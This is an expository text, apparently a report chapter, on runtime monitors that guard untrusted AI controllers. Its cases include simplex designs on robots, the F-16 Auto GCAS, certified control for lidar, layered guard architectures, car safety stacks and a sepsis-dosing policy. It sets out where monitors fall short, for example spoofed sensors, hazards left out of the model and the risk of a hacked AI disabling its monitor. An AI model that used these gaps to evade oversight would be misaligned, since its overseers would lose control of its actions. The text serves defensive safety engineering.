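Nesti and colleagues tested the simplex architecture with neural networks on two real machines. One was a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. A small network did the balancing, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The researchers approximated the recoverable region with an ellipsoid, the set of states for which *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px* < 1, where *x* lists the angles of the rod and arm and how fast each is changing, and *P* is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The value of *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px* serves as a single danger score, which is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the boundary.

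The monitor checked this score every two milliseconds. It switched to the fallback when the score reached 1 and returned control to the network once the score fell below 0.1. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network began to lose control of it. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again.

However, this monitor checked only the current state, not the state that the next command would produce, so the induction proof does not cover it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires predicting the next state, since one bad command could carry the rod out of the recoverable region between checks. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region. The design worked, and the problem never arose in their experiments.

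The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through corridors. Its monitor used lidar distances and no machine learning. As the rover neared an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a person reset it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

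The rover example also shows how easily a safety argument can again come to depend on an assumption about the AI. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers kept the protective zones at the rover's sides small to avoid constant false alarms. They justified this partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover stayed safe, but a monitor that makes no assumptions about the AI would have to enforce the speed limit itself.

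Nesti and colleagues isolated the network more carefully, running it in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another on the same physical computer. Only the second, protected virtual machine could command the motors. On the balancing rod, the monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. An AI that freezes or gets hacked can therefore send bad commands or none, but it should not be able to switch off the monitor.

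A fixed envelope has to allow for the worst conditions the machine might meet, so it forbids some actions that would be safe in better conditions. For example, a car's monitor might always plan for a wet road. To reduce this problem, Jäger and colleagues propose calculating the envelope for present conditions while the machine is running.

They tried this on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Whether its fallback can bring it back in time depends on how sharply the path bends. The researchers divided the possible bends into narrow ranges and worked out in advance the positions and headings from which the fallback would recover in each range. This took a laptop about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. During operation the monitor estimates which ranges the robot will meet while recovering. If *A*<sub>*k*</sub> is the recoverable region for range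 *k*, and *I* is the set of ranges ahead, the current region is

*R*<sub>now</sub> = ⋂<sub>*k*∈*I*</sub> *A*<sub>*k*</sub>,

the set of states that are recoverable in every range ahead. On a gentle curve the monitor no longer has to allow for a hairpin. The robot also had two fallbacks, one slower and one faster, and the monitor permitted an action if either could recover from it.

In simulation, this worked as the theory predicts. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 1 metre from the path. With a single fallback, the monitor took over by the time the robot was 0.60 or 0.66 metres off the path, depending on the fallback. With both, it sometimes took over only at 0.71 metres, which gave the main controller slightly more freedom.

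Looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead had been enough in the simulation, but the same setting let the physical robot stray as far as 11.4 metres. The mathematical model left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. Looking 0.5 seconds ahead reduced the worst deviation to 1.11 metres, which still broke the limit. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead kept the deviation below 0.69 metres in every run.

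Jäger and colleagues then used the monitor on a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the monitor intervened briefly about once per run. They had set the monitor to look 0.6 seconds ahead, a value between one that had failed some earlier tests and one that had passed them all. The margin therefore came from trial and error, not from the proof. They hope to replace this margin by including slip and delay in the offline calculation.

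An envelope that adapts to conditions also needs reliable information about them. The robot estimated the bend from nearby points on its path. Using many points smoothed out noise but could hide a sharp turn, while using few points caused false alarms. A car that switched between a 50-metre and a 77-metre envelope would similarly depend on correctly detecting whether the road was dry.

### A fighter jet and the ground

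The system that saved the student pilot over Arizona is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Unlike the laboratory machines, it has been in service for years. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond, it rolls the jet upright, pulls into a steep climb and hands back control. In simplex terms, the pilot is the high-performance controller and the climb is the fallback.

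A fighter needs only one escape manoeuvre because its engines are very powerful. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that slower planes climb less well but can turn quickly. A monitor for these planes has to choose among at least three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The extra escapes enlarge the recoverable region, much as the second fallback did for the delivery robot.

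Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's *Airman* magazine, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger, for example by making the jet go out of control.
2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, fight and keep close formation, and act only when it has to.
3. Prevent collisions.

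The FAA VAIL Project explains that a collision avoidance system may put preventing collisions last among its priorities because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. Needless climbs can also distract or disorient a pilot. A system that cannot confirm its sensor readings should switch itself off, since a climb based on a wrong reading could steer the jet into the ground.

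This order of priorities reverses the simplex rule for doubtful cases. A simplex monitor intervenes whenever an action might leave the recoverable region, whereas Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge unless a crash is nearly certain. The Auto GCAS rule is sensible when the main controller is a trained pilot who is usually right and can turn the monitor off. It is harder to justify for an untrusted AI, which stays in control whenever the monitor doesn't intervene. False alarms would still reduce performance, but they would no longer put the monitor at risk of being turned off, because an AI doesn't lose patience with them and good isolation stops it from disabling the monitor.

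The evidence that Auto GCAS works is strong. By the end of testing in 2010, it had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro. By the usual statistical rule, this gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about one recovery in 550, provided that real emergencies resemble the tests. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved after a confirmed case in July 2020. The highest count, 12 saves involving 13 pilots, is on the manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

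Flying an intact jet into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Other forces are adopting the technology. The US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. The Israeli news site Walla reported in December 2026 that Lockheed Martin will supply Israel with a system that can take control of an F-16 in an emergency and prevent a crash (*בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*).

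However, Auto GCAS mainly guards human pilots, although the Air Force has since tested AI-flown fighters. It also protects against only one well-modelled hazard. The ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and they know how the jet climbs. A pilot who has passed out does not make strange new manoeuvres. The record is good evidence that a monitor can prevent a specific, predictable accident, but it is little evidence that a monitor can keep an AI safe when the AI might fail in many ways.

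### Systems that fit the proof

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if monitors can check and enforce its safety without using AI to perceive the world or act in it. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays in its block of airspace qualifies. So does the York drone, if stalls and forbidden airspace are the only dangers that matter. A self-driving car does not, because its monitor needs AI to locate pedestrians and other vehicles. They note that some industry guidelines, including the ASTM F3269-17 standard for unmanned aircraft, endorse guarding AI with conventional monitors.

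Assuredly guarded systems can support very strong safety claims. Engineers normally cannot multiply the failure rates of two programs, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. But a monitor simple enough to verify completely may have no faults, in which case it does not fail on any input. Suppose an AI proposes something dangerous on one occasion in 1,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor contains any fault. A dangerous action then gets through on at most about one occasion in a million, even if every fault in the monitor matches a weakness of the AI. Here "no faults" means that all six assumptions in the table hold, not just that the code is correct.

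### What the proof leaves out

The proof allows for sensor errors only if engineers know how large those errors can be. Adding 2 metres to the stopping distance covers an obstacle that is up to 2 metres closer than it appears, but no margin helps if the sensor misses the obstacle, because the monitor then has no obstacle distance to compare with the stopping distance. Nesti and colleagues note that their rover would keep driving if a faulty or deceived lidar placed an obstacle too far away. They recommend a separate check on the sensors but did not build one. Auto GCAS can respond to doubtful readings by switching itself off, because a pilot is there to fly the jet. A driverless machine would need another safe response, and some cannot simply stop.

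The proof also covers only the hazards that engineers have put into the model. Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions between jets, so its developers built a second system, Auto ACAS, to do that. They then had to combine the two, since a climb that avoids a mountain could take the jet into another aircraft. Combining two correct monitors does not guarantee a correct system, because the jet can recover only if a single course of action avoids both dangers. The combined envelope can therefore be smaller than the overlap between the separate ones. For cars, the list of hazards is much longer. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and an AI driver might add new ones.

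Some harms cannot be described as states of the machine. The delivery robot's state was its distance from the path and its heading. It could stay within 1 metre of the path and still deliver someone's medicine to the wrong house. A robotaxi could drive perfectly while sending its passenger's location to a stalker. In both cases the position and speed are the same as on a harmless trip, so no limit on position and speed can distinguish the harmful trip from the harmless one.

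Engineers can sometimes add the missing facts to the state, such as the address on the parcel or the recipient of the data, but Zheng and colleagues caution that a monitor cannot check every property. Some properties depend on hidden physical conditions, future behaviour or information unavailable during operation, and others take too long to check. A monitor can calculate a stopping distance from only a speed, a delay and a braking rate, but whether an email will mislead its reader depends on what the reader already believes.

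## The view that the monitor needs better perception or evidence from the AI

The simplex proof assumes that the monitor's readings are correct to within a known margin, but a self-driving car usually relies on AI perception software to locate obstacles. Some engineers therefore think the top priority is to improve the monitor's information. They want either to give the monitor better perception of its own or to make the AI supply evidence that a simple monitor can check.

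### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as a conflict among three properties that a driving monitor needs. The monitor should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively. It should also be tolerant, meaning it raises few false alarms, and sensitive, meaning it misses few hazards in a wide range of ordinary conditions.

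A monitor needs good perception to catch dangers without raising too many false alarms, and on a public road this usually requires software too complex to verify. A monitor that only had to avoid one of these errors would be trivial to verify, because it could miss no dangers by never letting the car move, or raise no false alarms by never intervening. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

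Jackson and colleagues use snow to illustrate the conflict. Some of a lidar's laser pulses bounce off snowflakes just in front of the car. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than 10% of the readings from the lane ahead come from inside the stopping distance. It will not brake for a motorcycle that accounts for only 6% of them. Lowering the threshold to 5% would fix this, but the car would then brake on an empty road if snow produced 8% of the readings. No threshold can separate snow from motorcycles when they reflect similar shares of the pulses.

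The monitor would have to distinguish solid objects from snowflakes. Readings from a solid object lie close together, while readings from snowflakes are scattered, so a filter can count each reading's neighbours and discard the isolated ones. In Jackson and colleagues' version, this relies on about 2,000 lines of library code. The filter can also make mistakes, such as discarding a fallen branch because it is thin. If engineers put the filter inside the monitor, they have to verify all of it, which takes a lot of work. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took some 200,000 lines of handwritten proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

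### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues' remedy is to leave the filter in the untrusted part of the system and have the monitor check its result. They call this certified control. It relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. For the snow example it works as follows:

1. The lidar unit signs each reading with a secret code that it shares with the monitor but not with the AI controller, so the controller cannot alter or invent readings.
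2. The AI controller proposes an action, such as carrying on at the present speed, and filters out the snow by whatever method works best.
3. From the remaining readings, the controller selects a set that covers the lane ahead. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, the signed readings and any data needed to interpret them, such as the distance that they are meant to show is clear.
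4. The monitor checks the signatures. It then checks that every reading comes from at least the stopping distance away, that the readings extend to all four edges of the lane's cross-section, and that the gaps between neighbouring readings are small enough.
5. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

These checks are enough because light travels in straight lines. A reading from 60 metres away means nothing blocked that beam for 60 metres. Each beam in a row crosses an imaginary wall at the stopping distance at one point. If neighbouring points are at most *δ* apart, and the outermost points are within *δ* of the lane's edges, any stretch of the row longer than *δ* contains at least one point. An obstacle wider than *δ* and nearer than the wall would therefore have blocked a beam, and that beam's reading would have been too short to pass. The gap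 between rows sets a minimum height in the same way. With points 20 centimetres apart in level rows 30 centimetres apart, a valid certificate rules out any obstacle that is both wider than 20 centimetres and taller than 30.

The published proof makes a small error in allowing for rows that are not perfectly level. It adds the permitted unevenness to the gap between rows once, but should add it twice, because the upper row can bend upwards where the lower row bends downwards. If each row may stray by 5 centimetres, the certificate rules out obstacles taller than 40 centimetres, not 35. The error is easy to correct, but it shows where such proofs are vulnerable. Jackson and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the claim about marks on a line, but they argued the step from there to real obstacles by hand.

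The main attraction of the design is that a perception error that would have caused a missed hazard instead triggers an intervention, because the controller can omit evidence but cannot forge it. For example, if the filter mistakes a branch for snow, the controller leaves out the readings from the branch. This creates a hole in the grid, so the certificate fails and the car brakes. The drawback is a new source of false alarms, because the car also stops on a clear road if a bug prevents the controller from assembling a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this becomes a problem when stopping is itself risky.

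### Tests on a model car

The researchers built the lidar version on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates that left the confetti out. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificates.

The monitor took 32 lines of code, which the researchers proved correct by hand. The code that produced the certificates took 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many. All but 98 of those lines belonged to general-purpose libraries, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much coding work the researchers saved. It is a better measure of how much code they no longer had to trust, since a monitor that did its own filtering would have depended on those libraries. The researchers still had to trust the lidar unit and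 the brakes.

These were proofs of concept, and the researchers left some parts unfinished. The car could not measure its speed accurately, so the monitor always assumed top speed. The lidar readings were not signed, although a separate timing test suggested that signing and checking 100 readings would take only 1.4 milliseconds.

Jackson and colleagues also tried certificates for lane markings, using recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The controller submits a camera image and the lane lines it has inferred. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that matching marks appear in the image. It caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected lanes with faded paint or lines hidden behind queuing cars. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, too slow for a production car, and the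 researchers have not verified this monitor's code.

### Hazards without a certificate

Lidar is a favourable case because it gives direct physical evidence that something is absent. Even so, the certificate cannot rule out a tall, thin pole that fits between two beams, and the gaps between beams widen with distance. If a lidar unit's rows are two degrees apart, they are about 1.7 metres apart at 50 metres, so a certificate at that range could not rule out a crouching child. Rows a fifth of a degree apart would reduce the gap to about 17 centimetres. Because lidar measures shape, the monitor also cannot tell a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, so it must either stop for both or ignore both.

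Evidence is weaker when a hazard depends on what something means. Lane lines are a social convention, and a bright stripe in a camera image may be paint or sunlight reflected from a concrete barrier. Jackson and colleagues dealt with the barrier case by adding lidar readings that show whether the supposed line lies on the ground. In a test with one line of tape raised on a platform, the monitor correctly rejected the lane. But the controller also calculated where the ground was, and the monitor had to accept that calculation without checking it. A police officer's hand signal would be harder still, because signed pixels don't show what the gesture means without software that can interpret it.

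Sensors cannot measure future events, so a lidar certificate can show that the lane is empty now, but not that a pedestrian on the kerb will stay there. The monitor could apply a rule about how far pedestrians can move in a second, but it would then have to identify which readings come from a pedestrian.

Jackson and colleagues say their most basic assumption is that a logical argument can justify the controller's design. They doubt that this holds for end-to-end driving, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into steering and braking. They may be too pessimistic where the certificate is simple. The lidar certificate is evidence about the road, not about the network's reasoning, so a separate, equally untrusted program could assemble it for whatever action the network proposes.

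### Seven arrangements of guards

Bloomfield and Rushby describe much the same choice between a crude guard that engineers can assure and a better-informed one that they cannot. They compare seven architectures built from two kinds of guard. An action guard is conventional software that checks the AI's actions against a local model built by AI perception. A backup guard has its own simple, non-AI perception, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking.

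| | What guards the AI | Can engineers assure the system? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No |
| 2 | A backup guard | Yes, if its crude perception covers the hazards and people can accept its interventions |
| 3 | An action guard that uses the AI's own local model | No, because errors in that model mislead the guard too |
| 4 | A backup guard, plus an action guard that uses the AI's own local model | Yes, through the backup guard, which has to act less often |
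| 5 | An action guard with a separate local model from a second AI perception system | No, because neither local model is assured |
| 6 | An action guard using one local model that two different AI perception systems build together | Weakly |
| 7 | A backup guard, plus an action guard using one local model that two different AI perception systems build together | Yes, through the backup guard, which has weakly assured help |

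An action guard that uses the AI's local model inherits its blind spots, so neither will react to a pedestrian who is missing from that model. Such a guard can still be useful as a middle layer between the AI controller and a backup guard. If the controller identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a backup guard that cannot tell a box from a boulder brakes hard when the car gets close. The middle layer could treat the object as an unidentified obstruction and change lanes earlier. Nuclear power stations are similarly layered, with a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps it within bounds, and an assured shutdown system that acts if both fail. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, while the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rare.

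The car's safety claim likewise depends on the backup guard, so "yes" in the table is conditional. If simple perception cannot detect some serious hazard, the layers above may reduce the number of accidents but do not provide assurance against that hazard. Jackson and colleagues are pessimistic about whether simple perception can detect such hazards in driving.

A second perception system would help most if it failed in different circumstances from the first, but this is hard to establish. It could have a simpler job than the AI controller's, which includes recognizing a cyclist and telling which way she is looking. The monitor might only need to detect that something is there and keep the car well away from it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that a simpler model of the surroundings would be more trustworthy, but think this is hard to prove. The two models will also sometimes disagree,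 causing false alarms, and merging them can introduce errors, as it did in the Tempe crash.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to have the software check its own perception. It uses its model of the surroundings to predict the next sensor readings, and corrects the model when the predictions are slightly off. A large error triggers slower, more deliberate reasoning. For example, a car that the software has been tracking might suddenly vanish because a white lorry has pulled in front of it against a white sky. The software can add a possible lorry to the model, look for it and change lanes as a precaution. They claim only modest confidence in this design, enough to reduce the demands on a backup guard but not to replace one.

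Certified control is a variation on the action guard. Its monitor checks a sample of the raw data behind one claim, instead of using the AI's local model or building its own. This avoids the shared blind spot, at least for claims simple enough to check against sensor readings.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known action guard for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its rules make each road user responsible for certain precautions, so that no collision occurs if everyone follows them.

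The following-distance rule requires the car behind to stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front, even in the worst case within stated limits. In that case, the car in front brakes as hard as a car can, while the car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes at only a guaranteed minimum rate.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The car behind has a response time of half a second, may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 5 or more. It needs up to about 54 metres to stop. If the car in front brakes at no more than 8, it travels at least 25 metres before stopping, so a gap of about 29 metres is enough. A monitor that treated the car in front as a fixed obstacle would require a gap of about 54 metres.

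RSS can allow the shorter gap only because the local model represents the car in front as moving. If perception software mistakes a parked car for one travelling at 20 metres per second, RSS allows a gap of 29 metres where the car needs 54. Jackson and colleagues class RSS as tolerant and sensitive but probably not verifiable, because it depends on the car's full perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same criticism of NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, which is also designed to keep a car out of unsafe situations, and of REDriver, which checks planned routes against Chinese traffic law.

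### Letting a verified layer use the AI's output

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start from the other end, with a backup guard that works but is too crude. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, an AI drives the car while a verified safety layer looks for obstacles using lidar and geometry. The safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

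*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. Obstacles further away must be taller, which limits the car's speed. Suppose the smallest obstacle that matters is certain to show up only within 40 metres. With a half-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car can stop in that distance only from just under 40 miles per hour or less.

Perception Simplex cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in and can respond only with a full stop, so a vehicle parked in the next lane may halt the car. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the AI and the safety layer. When the AI proposes an unsafe plan, the safety layer sends back the constraint the plan would break, such as the location of an obstacle the AI missed, and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan too, and brakes only if that plan also fails. This does not weaken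 the safety argument, because the AI still cannot carry out any plan that the safety layer has not checked.

Sending information from the AI to the safety layer is more controversial, because safety standards normally keep unverified information out of a verified component. Bansal and colleagues' safety layer uses the AI's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

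They allow this only for AI outputs that neither feed into the AI's obstacle detector nor depend on it. This rule excludes, for example, software that cleans up sensor data before obstacle detection, since a fault there could hide the same obstacle from both the AI and the safety layer. Lane detection meets the condition, and Bansal and colleagues argue that any self-driving car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

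The comparison with brakes is too favourable, because engineers can assure brakes by conventional means. The independence condition is also weaker than it sounds. In the experiments, one neural network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same cameras and lidar, so bad input could make both wrong at once. The safety layer might then register an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane, and coast towards it instead of braking.

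Bansal and colleagues' formulas show that Synergistic Simplex gives less protection than Perception Simplex when lane detection and the AI's obstacle detection both fail. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the lane fault alone makes the car's plan unsafe, *f*<sub>2</sub> the chance that the obstacle fault does so if nothing catches it, and *f*<sub>3</sub> the chance that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe plan is then *f*<sub>1</sub> under Perception Simplex, *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub> under Synergistic Simplex, and *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> with no safety layer. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is 10% and the other two are 50%, these come to 10%, 32.5% and 55%. Bansal and colleagues correctly treat double failures as outside the guarantee of either design.

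In return, the car makes fewer unnecessary stops. The researchers tested the designs in a driving simulator, running each combination ten times with an obstacle that the AI failed to detect.

| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
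| Synergistic Simplex, using the AI's lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The improvement from one finished route to seven is large, even for so few runs. But with either guarded design, the car finished no routes where the obstacle was in its own lane, because each run ended when the car braked to a stop. The AI in this simulator could not accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in a different simulator, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs, sometimes by changing lanes before it had to brake. They have not yet tested both kinds of communication in one system.

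The setting was also easy, with clear weather and no other traffic. The guarantee assumes that sensors work and obstacles do not move, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee still applies to obstacles moving away from the car, and they think this makes it useful on motorways with separated carriageways.

### Two stacks in a Mercedes

Carmakers are already putting a learned and a conventional system in the same car. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the chipmaker NVIDIA developed an end-to-end AI stack (a complete set of driving software) that does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani, NVIDIA's vice president of automotive, says in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. If that description is right, the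 safety stack does more than check actions against the AI's local model.

Whether it counts as a backup guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense is less clear. NVIDIA describes the guardrails in Halos OS, its newer safety software, as deterministic and rule-based, but also says that they include "world model perception". According to NVIDIA's safety report, the perception software that builds the world model uses both deep learning and traditional signal processing. If the guardrails rely on the same kind of software, the information they act on may be hard to verify even if their rules are easy to check.

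The lidar methods would not work on this car as it stands. Mercedes-Benz's page on the system, *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, lists ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar.

NVIDIA's descriptions are evidence of what the company has built, but they give no failure rates for either stack and do not explain how the car settles a disagreement between them. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components, but the article does not explain how the evaluator decides. The CLA was the best performer in Euro NCAP's 2025 safety tests, but those tests cover crash protection and aids such as emergency braking, and do not isolate what the second stack contributes.

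In *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, the journalist La Rocco reports that on one test ride the car coped with lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks in the city centre without the driver having to take over. The safety stack did not prevent the car from making one right turn a little too briskly, and a cyclist had to swerve around it.

The companies are selling the system as driver assistance at Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, so a human must watch the road throughout. CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* reports that a limited version is already on sale in the United States for $1,950, and Mercedes-Benz plans a wider release there and in Germany in the first half of 2027. Mobility Engineering's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System* says, "Ultimately, the driver is responsible." In NVIDIA's safety report,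 the driver is also part of the design, because a Level 2 system responds to a failure by returning control to the driver.

NVIDIA also wants to use this kind of pairing in driverless cars. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes an AI driving model combined with "independent safety checks". Under the standard in NVIDIA's safety report, a car at that level of automation must keep operating safely after a failure until it reaches a condition of minimal risk.

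## The view that the AI itself must be made trustworthy

Verified envelopes and better-informed monitors both leave the AI untrusted and check what it proposes. But for some jobs, a monitor may have nothing useful to check. Engineers would then have to build confidence in the AI itself through its training data, training methods and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. They contrast it with their own dependability perspective, in which engineers trust the AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems.

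The case is strongest in medicine. Suppose an AI sets a drug dose for a critically ill patient and chooses half of what the patient needs. Doctors give both doses every day, so neither looks wrong. If the patient dies three weeks later, the death wouldn't reveal the error, because the illness might have been fatal anyway. A monitor could have prevented the error only by working out the better dose itself, which would make it a second dosing AI, as hard to assure as the first. Comparing thousands of patients might eventually show that the AI does harm, but too late for those already harmed. Engineers would therefore have to prevent such errors before the AI treats anyone.

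### A learned policy for sepsis

The usual example is sepsis. In septic shock, its severe form, fluids alone cannot maintain blood pressure, so doctors add vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40%, and doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, which used reinforcement learning on hospital records to recommend doses of both.

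Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a similar system and examined its safety. They used records of about 21,000 American patients for training and another 2,160 for testing. The system learned a policy, a rule that maps 47 facts about a patient to one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses. The typical vasopressor doses at the five levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Training rewarded the policy mainly when patients were alive after 90 days.

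The policy passed a common plausibility check, because mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended. This is weak evidence that the policy is good, since doctors may depart furthest from the usual doses when patients are sickest. The check also did not reveal the problem that the researchers found next.

Doctors change vasopressor doses gradually. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden rise can send it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Nothing in the policy's training discouraged sudden changes. Jia and colleagues worked out what the policy would have recommended at each step of the recorded cases. For 35% of patients, its recommended dose would have jumped at least once from zero to the highest level, or back, in a single step. The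 doctors had made such a change for 2.6% of patients.

The researchers then made two changes. They gave the policy an extra input, the change in dose since the previous step. They also added a term to the cost function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

*λ* max(|Δ*V*| − 0.75, 0),

where Δ*V* is the recommended dose minus the previous one and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The term is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows beyond that.

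| | Doctors | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a jump between zero and the highest level | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
| Share of the time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value of the policy | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The jumps fell by more than three-quarters but were still three times as common as under the doctors. The estimated value, the average reward predicted by a statistical model of the records, also fell, and the original policy lost about three-quarters of its advantage over the doctors. Some of that advantage may never have been real, because doctors rarely made such jumps and the records contain little evidence of what follows one.

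The experiment leaves some doubt about why the jumps fell, because the researchers did not test the two changes separately. As printed, the penalty depends on which dose has the highest score, and a tiny adjustment to the network usually doesn't change which dose that is. Ordinary training relies on the effects of tiny adjustments, so the penalty would not influence it. Either the researchers' code applies the penalty differently, or the new input caused most of the drop.

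The threshold also misses some large jumps. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither penalized nor counted, though it can hardly be much safer than a jump from zero to 0.786. In the researchers' plots, the modified policy's doses do appear to change more smoothly overall.

### What a dose limit would catch

The simplest monitor for this policy would block extreme doses. Doctors rarely give more than 1 microgram per kilogram per minute, so engineers might set the limit there. That limit would catch a gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point, but would almost never block this policy, whose highest dose is typically 0.786. Zero and 0.786 are both acceptable doses for some patients, but switching directly from one to the other is dangerous.

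However, a monitor that stores the previous dose can detect every such jump by subtraction. It could have blocked the jumps in all 170 remaining cases, perhaps by moving to the new dose in stages. Outside checks can therefore address the hazard in the best-known result from the sepsis example. When engineers can write a hazard down as a rule, a monitor works better than a training penalty, which makes the behaviour rarer but does not rule it out.

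The argument for making the AI itself trustworthy is stronger when a patient stays on a steady dose of 0.135 but needs 0.27. No rule about doses or dose changes would flag this, and Jia and colleagues' penalty would not correct it. Training has an advantage over monitoring here because the training records show who was alive 90 days later, while a monitor has to decide at the time. A policy can therefore in principle learn from harms that appear too late for any monitor, though whether it learns correctly depends on the data.

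### Later work on the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to four hazards, including leaving very low blood pressure untreated and giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazard. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made one of the four errors 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times, and the retrained version did so 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the doctors.

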